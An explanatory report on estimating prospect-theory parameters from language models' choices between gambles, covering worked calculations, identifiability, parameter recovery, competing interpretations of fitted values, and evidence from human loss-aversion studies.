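# Can prospect-theory parameters be identified and recovered from language model choices?

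## Prospect theory's parameters and what it means to recover them

Prospect theory is a mathematical model of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to explain choices that expected utility theory, from economics, could not explain. They revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. The model has a few numerical parameters, which describe how quickly people's sensitivity to gains and losses diminishes as the amounts grow, how far the weights they give to probabilities differ from the probabilities themselves, and how much more a loss matters to them than an equal gain. Researchers estimate these parameters by offering someone a set of gambles and searching for the values that best reproduce the person's choices.

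In recent years researchers have also estimated prospect-theory parameters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They describe gambles in prompts, have the language model pick an option in each, and use its choices to estimate risk attitude, loss aversion and the other parameters. These estimates are meaningful only if the choices determine them. Very different parameter values can predict the same choices, and a fitting program will still return one set. To check for this problem, researchers use parameter recovery. They simulate choices from known parameter values, fit prospect theory to the simulated choices, and see whether the estimates match the known values.

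### One gamble, worked through

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, put 35 pairs of gambles to several language models, using a set that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had designed for a 2010 study in Vietnam. One pair reads:

- Option K: a 50% chance to win $1 and a 50% chance to lose $4.
- Option U: a 50% chance to win $30 and a 50% chance to lose $16.

Each option is a mixed gamble, with a possible gain and a possible loss. On average, U earns $7.00 and K loses $1.50, so a chooser who cared only about the average would take U.

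Prospect theory first converts dollars into subjective value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used a power function:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The exponent α sets the curvature of the value function. When α is 1, every extra dollar counts the same, and when it is below 1, each dollar counts for less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, and when it is 1, a loss weighs as much as an equal gain. With α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the $30 gain has a value of 30^0.88 = 19.95. The $16 loss has a value of −25.81, which is 16^0.88 = 11.47 multiplied by −2.25.

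Next the theory replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function has one parameter:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. With γ = 0.61, chances of 10%, 50% and 90% get weights of 0.19, 0.42 and 0.71, so rare outcomes count for too much and likely ones for too little.

The value V of a mixed gamble is the weighted sum of its two outcomes. For U, this is 0.42 × 19.95 − 0.42 × 25.81, or −2.47 with the unrounded weight. The same calculation gives −2.78 for K. U still has the higher value, but its $8.50 advantage in average earnings corresponds to a value difference, ΔV, of only 0.32.

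When both outcomes are gains, the smaller gain counts as certain and only the additional value of the larger gain is weighted: V = v(y) + w(p)(v(x) − v(y)), where x is the larger gain, p is its probability, and y is the smaller gain. Another option in the same set pays $40 with probability 30% and $10 otherwise. Its value is 7.59 + 0.318 × (25.69 − 7.59) = 13.35.

Other weighting functions are in use. The main rival comes from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, and its fuller form has two parameters:

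w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ)

In Prelec's function, γ again controls the bend, while δ raises or lowers the whole curve. At δ = 1, the curve crosses the line of undistorted probability at 1/e, about 37%, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.65, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.45 at δ = 1 and 0.39 at δ = 1.2. Prelec's γ and Tversky and Kahneman's γ are different quantities. When both are 0.61, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.45 in Prelec's function (with δ = 1) and 0.42 in theirs.

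So far the theory is deterministic. Since ΔV favours U, it predicts U every time. People are less regular than that. Stott, in *Cumulative Prospect Theory’s Functional Menagerie*, collected eight papers in which participants faced the same pair of gambles more than once, and found that they mostly reversed themselves at rates of 10% to 30%. Language models can also vary from one query to the next. A choice rule therefore turns the value difference into a probability, and the usual one is the logit rule:

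P = 1 / (1 + exp(−μΔV))

The multiplier μ is choice sensitivity. With the 0.32 advantage, U is chosen 58% of the time when μ = 1 and 96% of the time when μ = 10. Stott fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule to human choices over 90 pairs of gambles. The best combination was the power value function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting function (δ = 1) and the logit choice rule. He also found that the functions interact, so the best option for one component depended on the others.

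### The 1992 benchmark

The values α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 in the example are Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, and most papers on language models compare their results with them. The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three one-hour sessions comparing gambles with lists of sure amounts. Those comparisons gave a certainty equivalent for each gamble, the sure amount the student valued as much as the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the equations to each student's data separately by nonlinear regression and reported the medians.

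| Parameter | What it governs | Neutral value | 1992 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| α, curvature | how fast extra money loses its pull | 1 | 0.88 |
| λ, loss aversion | the weight of losses against gains | 1 | 2.25 |
| γ, probability weighting | how far weights depart from probabilities | 1 | 0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses |
| δ, elevation | the height of Prelec's curve | 1 | not in their function |
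| μ, choice sensitivity | how reliably the better option wins | none | not estimated |

The worked example used 0.61 for both gains and losses because Wang and colleagues also fit a single γ. Tversky and Kahneman called the estimation of so complex a model "problematic" and emphasized qualitative patterns. Their estimates have since become a firmer benchmark. For instance, *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses 0.88 and 2.25 as the values for human participants. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, also quote a second figure for λ, about 1.96, from a recent meta-analysis.

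Notation differs between papers, so this report uses the symbols in the table from here on. Wang and colleagues write σ for curvature. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) do the same in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* and write β for choice sensitivity. Prelec's original α and β are γ and δ here.

### From repeated answers to estimates

One answer to one question gives very little information, so researchers repeat the question and count the answers. Wang and colleagues asked each of their 35 questions 256 times, which gave 8,960 answers per model in each condition. Ge and colleagues repeated theirs 10 times with identical inputs.

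Suppose a model picks U in 150 of 256 answers, or 58.6%. Maximum likelihood scores each candidate set of parameters by how probable it makes that count, and keeps the set with the best score. If U came back Y times in n answers, the question contributes

Y ln P + (n − Y) ln(1 − P)

to the log-likelihood, and the contributions add up across questions. With the 1992 values and μ = 1, the predicted share is 57.9% and the score is −173.7. With μ = 10 the predicted share is 96% and the score drops to −347.5, so the search moves towards the lower sensitivity. Least squares does a similar job by minimising the squared gap between observed and predicted shares: 0.00005 in the first case, 0.14 in the second. Ge and colleagues fit their models this way.

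The likelihood formula assumes that the answers are independent draws. This assumption is doubtful when earlier decisions stay in the prompt, as they did in Wang and colleagues' set-up, because a model may then repeat itself or balance its picks. If it does, 256 answers may carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

Fitting programs also search within limits that the researcher sets. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) confines α to between 0.3 and 1.3, λ to between 0.5 and 5, and μ to between 0 and 10. An estimate that lands on a limit, called a boundary estimate, usually means that values beyond the limit would fit the data at least as well, so the reported value reflects the limit.

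μ is related to, but distinct from, the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness when a language model generates text. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) derives the relationship for answers that are a single token, the unit of text a model emits at each step. The model assigns every possible token a score. Let κ be the factor that converts differences in value into differences in score, and τ the sampling temperature. The choice probabilities depend on κ and τ only through their ratio, κ/τ, which μ estimates.

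The researcher sets the temperature τ, while κ is a property of the model. In principle, halving the temperature doubles μ and leaves α, γ and λ unchanged. Values of μ are therefore comparable only at the same temperature, and published studies have used different ones. Wang and colleagues used 0.7, and Ge and colleagues used 1. Marks and Vollberg requested 0.5, but three of their models may have run at a different temperature, because the service they used does not report the temperature it applies. The simple inverse relationship between μ and temperature also fails when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the temperature then affects every word of the reasoning.

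### Identifiable and weakly identified

The 150 answers out of 256 determine only one number, μΔV = ln(150/106) = 0.35, which depends on four unknowns. More questions give more equations, but these help determine the unknowns only if they are independent of each other.

A model is identifiable on a set of gambles if no two parameter sets predict the same choice probabilities there. A toy case shows how this can fail:

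- You observe that a × b = 6. Then a = 2 with b = 3 fits perfectly, and so does a = 1 with b = 6.
- Measuring the product a million times more precisely does not help.

Prospect theory has the same problem on some gambles. If every outcome in a question is a loss, λ multiplies every term, so the choice probability depends on μ and λ only through their product. Ge and colleagues point this out for their own design, and when they fitted the standard version of the model, the estimates of λ and μ were both at the upper limit of 1,000 for several language models. In questions like the one between K and U, every probability is 50%, so w(0.5) multiplies every term. Changing γ then only rescales ΔV, as changing μ does. The choice probability therefore depends on γ and μ only through the product μ × w(0.5).

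Weak identification is harder to notice. Suppose a second instrument reports a × b + a/1000, and both instruments are accurate to one decimal place. Exact readings would determine a and b, but at this accuracy a could be almost anything.

Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, gives a realistic example from expected utility theory, with the utility function (ω + x)^α, where ω is existing wealth. Both parameters affect how curved the function is. An even chance of 1 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of 0.449 when α = 0.2 and ω = 1.5, 0.448 when α = 0.4 and ω = 1, and 0.447 when α = 0.6 and ω = 0.5. Cueva's simulated choosers answer such questions with random error whose standard deviation is 0.1, which is too large for the answer to reveal even this threefold difference in α when ω changes with it. Prospect theory has similar trade-offs between curvature and probability weighting,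 and between curvature and noise.

Language models add another difficulty because many of them hardly vary their answers. In the earlier choice between K and U, with α = 0.88, U has the higher value for every λ below 2.34. If a model picks U 256 times out of 256, we can conclude only that its λ is below 2.34, and more repeats won't narrow that range. Marks and Vollberg had this problem in a stock-trading task made up entirely of mixed gambles. They interpreted λ only where the fitted model predicted fewer than 98% of choices correctly, and only one of their six combinations of language model and condition met that criterion.

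### Fixing the scale

Researchers close some of these gaps by convention. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) observe that many models become identifiable only once the researcher sets one parameter to an arbitrary value, called a scaling constraint. They argue that this amounts to a strong assumption about the process under study.

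Van Maanen and Miletić's clearest example is signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells a faint signal from noise. Its parameters are the signal strength, the threshold for reporting a signal, and the spread of the noise. The rates of hits and false alarms cannot determine all three, so researchers conventionally fix the spread at 1. Van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 observers whose thresholds rose with an outside factor. With the spread fixed at 1, the factor correlated strongly with the threshold, which was correct. When they fixed signal strength at 1 instead, the factor was most closely related to the spread of the noise. When they fixed the threshold at 1, still using the same data, the factor had a weak negative correlation with signal strength.

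Prospect theory's scaling constraint is easy to miss because it is built into the formula. Choices alone cannot determine how many units of value a dollar is worth. If the value function were v(x) = kx^α, choices would depend on k and the sensitivity μ only through their product, μ × k. The standard form sets k = 1, so that one dollar is worth one unit for every chooser, and μ absorbs any difference in scale. As a result, the size of μ depends on the unit of money. With α = 0.88, restating every gamble in cents multiplies all values by 57.5, so μ must be divided by 57.5 to leave the predictions unchanged. Ge and colleagues divide all payoffs by the largest in the batch before fitting, so their sensitivities cannot be compared directly with sensitivities estimated in dollars.

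Wang and colleagues' choice rule has no multiplier, so it fixes μ at 1 in addition to fixing k at 1. The data could have informed μ, but with μ fixed, α, γ and λ have to account for how consistent or erratic the model's choices are.

Estimating λ from gambles without mixed outcomes also requires an assumption about scale. Ge and colleagues used three base gambles, each in a gain version and a loss version. The gain versions determine μ and the loss versions determine μ × λ, so dividing the second by the first gives λ only if μ is the same in both. A language model that answers loss questions less consistently would get a low λ, even though it never had to weigh a loss against a gain. Ge and colleagues' preferred specification drops λ and reports separate sensitivities for gains and losses, with their ratio as a stand-in for loss aversion. Using the ratio this way still means interpreting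 a difference in consistency as a difference in value. Mixed gambles avoid this problem because a single option contains both a gain and a loss, which have to be weighed against each other.

### The recovery procedure

Algebra can expose an exact failure of identification. Weak identification depends on the particular gambles, the number of repeats and the fitting method, and the practical way to find it is to simulate:

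1. Take the gambles from the study, with the same number of repeats per question.
2. Choose true values for the parameters, say α = 0.88, γ = 0.61, λ = 2.25 and μ = 1.
3. Compute the predicted probability of each choice and draw random answers from it.
4. Fit the model to those answers with the same method, limits and starting points as for the real data.
5. Repeat many times, and again for other true values across the plausible range.
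6. Compare the estimates with the true values, parameter by parameter. Look for bias, for scatter, and for errors that move together, such as an α that comes out high whenever μ comes out low.

Descriptions of parameter recovery differ on where the true values come from. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* starts with estimates fitted to real participants, simulates data from them, and refits the model. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* has the researcher choose the values. In its example, a virtual learner's two parameters are 0.2 and 3, and a sound fit should return numbers close to those. Starting from real estimates keeps the test relevant, but if the original fit was inaccurate, the simulation covers the wrong range of parameter values. A grid of chosen values is safer for a population as unfamiliar as language models.

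The parametric bootstrap uses a similar procedure for a narrower purpose. It simulates many new datasets from the fitted parameters, refits the model to each, and takes the spread of the results as a confidence interval. Ge and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic datasets from each fit, with 20 simulated answers per question, and took the middle 95% of the refitted values. This interval measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if the fitted model were exactly right, but it doesn't test whether the model is right. For one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues obtained a narrow 95% interval for α of 0.578 to 0.592. Yet the same fit missed the actual choice shares by 33 percentage points on average, and they judged the fit unreliable.

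Successful recovery shows that the design could reveal the parameters of a chooser who followed prospect theory, but it also leaves open whether the actual chooser does. *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior*, written for neuroscientists, describes successful recovery as a check that the modelling is self-consistent, whether or not the model reflects reality. If a language model always took the option with the smaller possible loss, the fitting program would still return values for α, γ and λ, even on a design that had passed every recovery test. The tutorial also warns that some parameters of a model may recover while others do not, so a good result for α is no evidence about λ. Failure is easier to interpret, because in a simulation the model is true by construction and the answers are independent. A parameter that can't be recovered there has little chance with real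 data from the same gambles.

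## Two readings of the fitted numbers: as risk attitudes and as summaries of choices

Suppose that fitting prospect theory to a language model's choices gives a λ of 2.3. One researcher might treat λ as a risk attitude that the model has and conclude that the model is loss averse. Another might treat it as part of a summary of the model's choices, and conclude only that the prospect-theory equations reproduce those choices well when λ is 2.3. Published work contains both readings, and they need different evidence.

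### Attitudes from certainty equivalents

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, read the fitted numbers as risk attitudes. They described utility functions as mathematical representations of behavioural biases, so fitting one to a language model's answers would measure the model's biases and let them be compared with people's. For risk and loss, they used 56 gambles and sampled each 100 times at a temperature of 1.

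One of Ross and colleagues' gambles has a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100. The prompt lists seven sure losses between those amounts, and the model accepts or rejects each. If it accepts a sure loss of $82.29 and rejects one of $100, its certainty equivalent lies between them. Ross and colleagues then fitted the equations to the certainty equivalents by nonlinear regression, as Tversky and Kahneman did. They estimated λ and separate values of curvature and probability weighting for gains and for losses, but not μ, because their method has no choice rule.

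Ross and colleagues tested nine language models, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed their competence test, which required a single consistent switching point in more than 80% of answers. The fitted equations accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's certainty equivalents and 92% of the variation in GPT-4 Turbo's. Ross and colleagues concluded that both models were less risk averse than people about gains and did not distort the probabilities of gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo distorted probabilities more than people do, and GPT-4 was risk averse where people tend to seek risk. The prompts stated each gamble's expected value, so a model could answer by comparing two numbers, which may partly explain the lack of distortion for gains.

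### Attitudes from switching points

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, took price lists from the Vietnamese study that also supplied the choice between K and U, and roughly halved the amounts. In every row of the first list, option A pays $20 with probability 30% and $5 otherwise. Option B pays a prize with probability 10% and $2 otherwise, and the prize rises from $34 in row 1 to $850 in row 14. The model names the last row in which it would choose A.

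B has the higher average payoff once the prize passes $77. A chooser who cared only about averages would take A up to row 7, where the prize is $75, and B from row 8, where it is $92. These choices imply that A is worth more in row 7 and B is worth more in row 8. If γ is 1, both inequalities hold only when α is between 0.89 and 1.02. A different γ gives a different range for α, so Jia and colleagues used a second list to narrow the two parameters together. A third list, of mixed gambles, gave a range for λ.

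Each reported value is the midpoint of a final range, which can obscure how wide the range was. In the third list, the latest switch the prompt allowed was after row 6. With α = 0.695, switching there is consistent with any λ from 4.8 to 13.5. The midpoint of that range is 9.15, close to the largest λ reported for Claude 3 Opus, 9.16.

They ran the lists 300 times per model. The table gives the mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets and their curvature parameter converted to α. Their γ is a parameter in Prelec's probability weighting function.

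| Chooser | α | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4-Turbo | 0.40 (0.16) | 1.18 (0.23) | 1.48 (0.35) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 (0.02) | 0.76 (0.26) | 6.32 (2.84) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 (0.20) | 0.88 (0.26) | 2.33 (0.85) |
| Human comparison sample | 0.52 (0.33) | 0.69 (0.23) | 3.47 (3.92) |

Jia and colleagues read these numbers as tendencies that would also appear outside the lists. ChatGPT's γ was above 1, meaning that it gave unlikely outcomes less weight than their probabilities, so they suggested that it might give more conservative answers in conversation and avoid rare scenarios when writing. They also added personas to the prompts and tested which personal characteristics changed the parameters. They discussed a possible bias against minority users because Claude's fitted exponent, α, was slightly lower (by 0.04 to 0.06) for homosexual, bisexual and asexual personas.

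Developers have replaced every model in both studies, so as descriptions of language models both are now mainly of historical interest, but the studies' methods are still in use.

### Personality prompts

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, used prospect-theory parameters as the measured outcome of an experiment. They told language models to adopt a personality, varied the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) one at a time, and estimated the parameters at each level of the trait.

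They made two changes to Ross and colleagues' method. They asked the model to state its certainty equivalent directly, since accepting or rejecting a list of amounts had given unstable results for losses. They also chose new gambles, because by their account none of the 56 that Ross and colleagues used was mixed. Without mixed gambles, certainty equivalents contain no information about λ. Take a gamble that loses $x with probability p and nothing otherwise, and let $c be the sure loss that the chooser considers equally bad. Then

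λc^α = w(p)λx^α

and λ cancels, so every value of λ fits equally well. Of the 56 gambles that Hartley and colleagues list as replacements, 32 have both a possible gain and a possible loss.

Without a personality prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash all had parameters close to 1. When the prompt specified more openness, α tended to rise in GPT-4o (a rank correlation of 0.52) and Claude 3 Sonnet (0.41), as Hartley and colleagues expected from research on people, but it tended to fall in Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.33) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.51). Of the five traits, only openness correlated significantly with curvature in GPT-4o.

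Hartley and colleagues concluded that the prompts had changed the models' attitudes to risk, but the low-openness prompt might instead have led the models to play a character who calculates badly, because it also tells them that they are unintelligent and unanalytical. Bad calculation would move their certainty equivalents away from the expected value. This would fit GPT-4o's results, since no level of openness made it risk seeking about gains.

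### The case for reading attitudes

The strongest argument for the attitude reading is that economists have used these designs on people for decades, so researchers know what the questions are meant to measure and have human estimates for comparison. However, the published questions and people's answers to them may be in a language model's training data. Ross and colleagues could not rule this out. Hartley and colleagues took their gambles from a dataset that contains no human certainty equivalents, so that a model would not have memorised any.

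Language models are also easier to test repeatedly than people, who get tired and remember earlier questions. A researcher can put the same question to a model hundreds of times and clear the history between runs. Ross and colleagues collected 5,600 answers from each model, which makes random error very small.

A model that calculates the expected value every time will also produce narrow confidence intervals. Hartley and colleagues' 95% interval for GPT-4o's α runs from 0.99 to 1.00, and all five intervals for Gemini 1.5 Pro run from 1.00 to 1.00. The starting point of the search cannot explain these results, because the search began from the 1992 human medians. The intervals come from resampling 15 runs, so their width depends on how closely the runs agree. For almost every gamble in the 1992 set, GPT-4o's median answer was the expected value, such as $5 for a 5% chance of $100, which people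 valued at $14. It is harder to say whether a model that answers this way has a neutral attitude to risk or is only doing arithmetic.

Fitted values also differ between models, such as the λ values of 1.48 and 6.32 in Jia and colleagues' table, and they change with the prompt. Neither pattern would be likely if the parameters were only noise. A difference between two fits shows that the answers differed, but not that the parameter with the different value is the right one to explain them.

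Some of the best support for stable risk attitudes comes from studies that did not fit prospect theory:

- *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six language models by risk attitude on three tasks. Five of them kept the same order on every task once the analysis left out the sixth, Grok 4. This is a small sample, and leaving out the exception makes the agreement look better than it was.
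- *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) used certainty equivalents to find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to risk. Pushing the activity along that direction changed the model's choices between gambles, its judgements of how risky things were, and what it wrote about risky events. Certainty equivalents therefore seem to reflect something inside the model that also affects other behaviour.
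- Buchanan and Foster gave twelve language models choices between investments and found all twelve risk averse. They could also train a model to have a risk attitude that they had chosen in advance. They describe language models as "agents with stable and measurable preferences", although the strength of a preference changed when they moved an option or added a clearly worse one.

This evidence makes it plausible that some language models have risk attitudes, but it gives less support to the separate numbers from a prospect-theory fit. A certainty equivalent can be informative about a model even when its division into α and γ is arbitrary. Buchanan and Foster avoided that division by estimating a single risk parameter. Because some common forms of utility cannot identify risk preferences, they chose one in which the difference between two options always changes steadily with the parameter.

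The fitted parameters also seem to depend on how researchers ask. Marks and Vollberg had language models rate how gains and losses would feel. When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, which is extremely strong diminishing sensitivity. When two of the models rated all the amounts together, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Most of the models also rated gains as more intense than equal losses, but this asymmetry largely disappeared in their choices. Ratings of feelings need not follow the same value function as choices, but anyone who reports a single curvature for a model has to explain why one way of asking is the right one.

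### Parameters as a summary

Ge and colleagues take the more cautious position in their discussion of limitations, calling their parameters "a descriptive summary rather than a definitive mechanism" and recommending that readers rely on robust qualitative comparisons instead of precise values. Their results support this recommendation. Two versions of prospect theory fitted about equally well but gave α values of 0.04 and 0.87 for the same human participants. Both versions still supported the broad conclusion that language models trained for mathematical reasoning behave differently from conversational ones.

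Ge and colleagues also tested their fits on choices they had not used for fitting. This is the natural test for a summary, because a good summary should predict new choices. A summary can pass even if nothing inside the model corresponds to α or γ.

Marks and Vollberg's choice data show that the two readings can differ in practice. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of their nine language models, partly because its parameters captured a habit of taking the sure option when both options had the same average payoff. The parameters summarise the choices well, since the equations predict what the models do. But a model that maximises the average payoff and breaks ties in favour of the sure option may have no further aversion to risk or loss, even if the fit returns an α slightly below 1 or a λ slightly above 1.

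The summary reading also has limits, because parameters that summarize one set of choices well can mispredict others. Suppose two choosers both have α = 0.88 and the same λ, but one has γ = 1 and μ = 0.84 and the other has γ = 0.61 and μ = 1, using Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function. On pairs like K and U, where every probability is 50%, the two choosers have identical choice probabilities. But when offered a 5% chance of $100 or a sure $8, the first takes the gamble 6% of the time and the second 79% of the time. Either set of parameters summarizes the original choices well, but at least one will badly mispredict the new choice. Predictions are safe only for gambles similar to those in the fit, or where all the well-fitting parameter sets agree.

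### What each reading requires

A researcher can interpret a model's fitted λ of 2.3 as loss aversion only if the choices determine λ. If λ = 1 with a different curvature or sensitivity would predict the same choices, the data do not show loss aversion. Similarly, a researcher who says that a persona changed α has to rule out a change in γ or μ that would explain the choices equally well.

A researcher who uses the parameters as a summary of choices can accept several sets that fit equally well, provided they give the same predictions for the gambles of interest. However, individual parameters then can't support conclusions alone. Even a qualitative claim, such as that model A has a lower α than model B, isn't robust if another equally good fit reverses the order. Comparing how often the two models take the sure option on these gambles is safer and doesn't require prospect theory.

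The choice between the two readings matters less for some purposes with newer language models. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured certainty equivalents without fitting prospect theory and found that recent models are mostly more consistent and closer to risk neutral, because they more often calculate expected values. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average changed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were shown together or separately. Mikaelson and colleagues also note that a chooser may prefer a sure amount because it dislikes risk or because it has little use for more money. Economic models often combine these two reasons in one parameter, so even a unique value of α would not show which one applies.

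The disagreement between the two readings therefore comes down to a few questions that researchers can test:

- Can very different values of α, γ, λ and μ predict the same choices on the gambles that researchers actually use?
- Does a narrow confidence interval mean that the choices determine a parameter, or only that the model repeats its answers?
- If a simulated chooser has known parameters, does the fitting method recover them?
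- When a parameter differs between two models or two prompts, does the difference survive a change in the weighting function, the choice rule or the gambles?

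## The case from human data that such estimates are unreliable

Research on human participants in psychology and economics supports the sceptical view that a realistic number of choices is not enough to identify one person's prospect-theory parameters. The loss-aversion parameter, λ, is the hardest to identify because other parts of the model can have the same effect on choices. In simulations, where the researcher knows the true parameters, the fits often fail to recover them.

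### Loss aversion without λ

The general form of prospect theory allows the value function to have separate exponents for gains (α⁺) and losses (α⁻). Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, ran a recovery study with simulated choosers who all had the same parameter values. They refitted the model both by maximum likelihood, separately for each chooser, and by a hierarchical Bayesian method, which fits all choosers at once and pulls unusual estimates towards the group's average. The hierarchical estimates were somewhat closer to the true values.

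The more troubling result was that prospect theory with unconstrained parameters can produce loss-averse choices without λ. Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, cite the study as showing that separate exponents for gains and losses can lead to serious misestimation of λ, so they used a single α for both.

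The algebra shows why. A gain of x dollars has the value x^α⁺ and a loss of x dollars has the value −λx^α⁻, so a loss outweighs an equal gain by a factor of

λ · x^(α⁻ − α⁺)

This factor rises with λ and, when x is above 1, with α⁻. The table gives the factor for three choosers with α⁺ = 0.88.

| λ | α⁻ | Factor at $20 | Factor at $50 | Factor at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.88 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
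| 1.50 | 0.984 | 2.05 | 2.25 | 2.42 |
| 1.00 | 1.087 | 1.86 | 2.25 | 2.59 |

The chooser in the last row has λ = 1, which conventionally means no loss aversion, yet a $50 loss counts 2.25 times as much as a $50 gain. If most of the losses in a study are near $50 and the choices are noisy, the three rows fit almost equally well, and the estimated λ depends largely on chance. Setting α⁻ equal to α⁺ removes the trade-off, because λ is then the only parameter that can make losses count more than gains in the value function.

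Walasek and Stewart point out in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task* that separate exponents also make λ depend on the unit of money. If we restate all the amounts in cents for the chooser in the middle row, λ has to fall from 1.50 to 0.93 to keep the predictions the same. Judged by λ, the same choices then show loss aversion when the amounts are in dollars, but slightly less weight on losses than on gains when they are in cents.

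Assuming equal exponents for gains and losses is convenient but may be wrong. In *Estimating parametric loss aversion with prospect theory*, Balcombe and colleagues (2019) fitted the model to the choices of 384 farmers in Ghana and rejected equal exponents when they used power functions. Most of the farmers were mildly loss averse, and they became more so as the payoffs grew. Balcombe and colleagues argue that researchers should test the assumption before imposing it and, if it fails, average loss aversion over a range of amounts. Both camps agree that, when the exponents differ, a λ reported without the size of the stakes has no clear meaning.

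Probability weights can also account for loss aversion that λ would otherwise capture. Scheibehenne and Pachur let the weighting function have a different elevation for losses than for gains, with higher elevation meaning larger weights. When they fitted 64 people separately, the median λ was only 1.12, half of the 1992 value. But the median elevation was 0.84 for gains and 2.46 for losses, so a 50% chance has a weight of 0.46 for a gain and 0.71 for a loss. A chooser with these median values would weigh a coin-toss loss about 1.74 times as heavily as an equal gain, with most of the difference coming from the probability weights rather than λ.

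### Coin tosses

One popular way to measure λ seems to avoid these problems. The researcher offers a series of coin tosses, such as a 50% chance to win $20 and a 50% chance to lose $10, and the participant accepts or rejects each one. Walasek and Stewart list 15 studies that used this task, with 36 to 512 tosses per person. The average λ ranged from 1.15 to 2.37 in the studies that reported one.

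Coin tosses can't separate loss aversion from curvature, so Walasek and Stewart set both exponents to 1. The model then becomes an ordinary logistic regression:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + μ · w(0.5) · (gain − λ · loss)

Here P is the probability of accepting, and b is a general tendency to accept or reject regardless of the amounts. λ is the regression's coefficient for losses divided by its coefficient for gains, with the minus sign dropped.

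Different combinations of b and λ can produce similar choices. For example, a chooser with λ = 1.6 and b = 0 is loss averse, while one with λ = 1 and b = −3 weighs losses and gains equally but is reluctant to accept any toss. With μ · w(0.5) equal to 0.5, both are indifferent to a toss that wins $16 or loses $10. When the gain is $12, the first is indifferent at a loss of $7.50 and the second at $6. When the gain is $20, the losses are $12.50 and $14. To tell these choosers apart, we'd have to locate their indifference points to within a dollar or so, from yes-or-no answers to gambles whose amounts typically change in $2 steps.

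Walasek and Stewart used simulations to test how reliable the estimates are. They used 100 coin tosses, with every combination of gains and losses from $2 to $20 in $2 steps, and simulated 50 sessions for each of several thousand sets of true parameter values. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate fell below 1.99 in 30% of cases and above 2.62 in another 30%. By contrast, the simulations almost perfectly recovered the share of tosses that a chooser would accept. They conclude that researchers using this task would do better to count acceptances, although the count applies only to that set of tosses.

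Errors of this size can make research on individual differences unreliable. In one well-known brain-imaging study, λ correlated at 0.85 with a neural measure of loss aversion across 16 people. Walasek and Stewart simulated samples of 15 to 35 people in which the true correlation was 0.65, then replaced each true λ with the kind of estimate the task produces. The resulting correlations ranged from −0.73 to 0.77, with a median of 0.10.

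They call recovery poor even with more than a thousand trials, which seems too harsh. In a second simulation, where the true λ was 1.26, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21 after 64 tosses and 0.07 after 640. A spread of 0.07 is easily small enough to distinguish 1.26 from 1 or 2.25. The simulation is evidence against relying on 64 questions per person, but it doesn't show that λ can't be recovered with enough data.

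More data won't help, however, if the fitted model leaves out b. Without b, the regression estimates a λ of about 1.6 for the reluctant chooser above, whose true λ is 1, and more answers only make the wrong estimate more precise. When Walasek and Stewart refitted the data from their earlier experiments with b set to zero, the fit became significantly worse for between 15% and 48% of participants. They also cite evidence that people choose a mixed gamble over a sure $0 more readily than they accept the same gamble in a yes-or-no task, so some of the apparent loss aversion may be a preference for leaving things as they are.

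### True values that are hard to recover

The same estimation method can recover a parameter well for one chooser and badly for another, even on identical gambles. In *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation*, Sloman, Broomell and Kusuma (2020) simulated 300 choosers who each made 200 choices between randomly generated gambles that paid a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise. A third of the choosers had α = 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8. The fit held γ and μ at their true value of 0.5 and estimated only α. The estimates were close to the true value when α was 0.8 but varied widely when it was 0.2.

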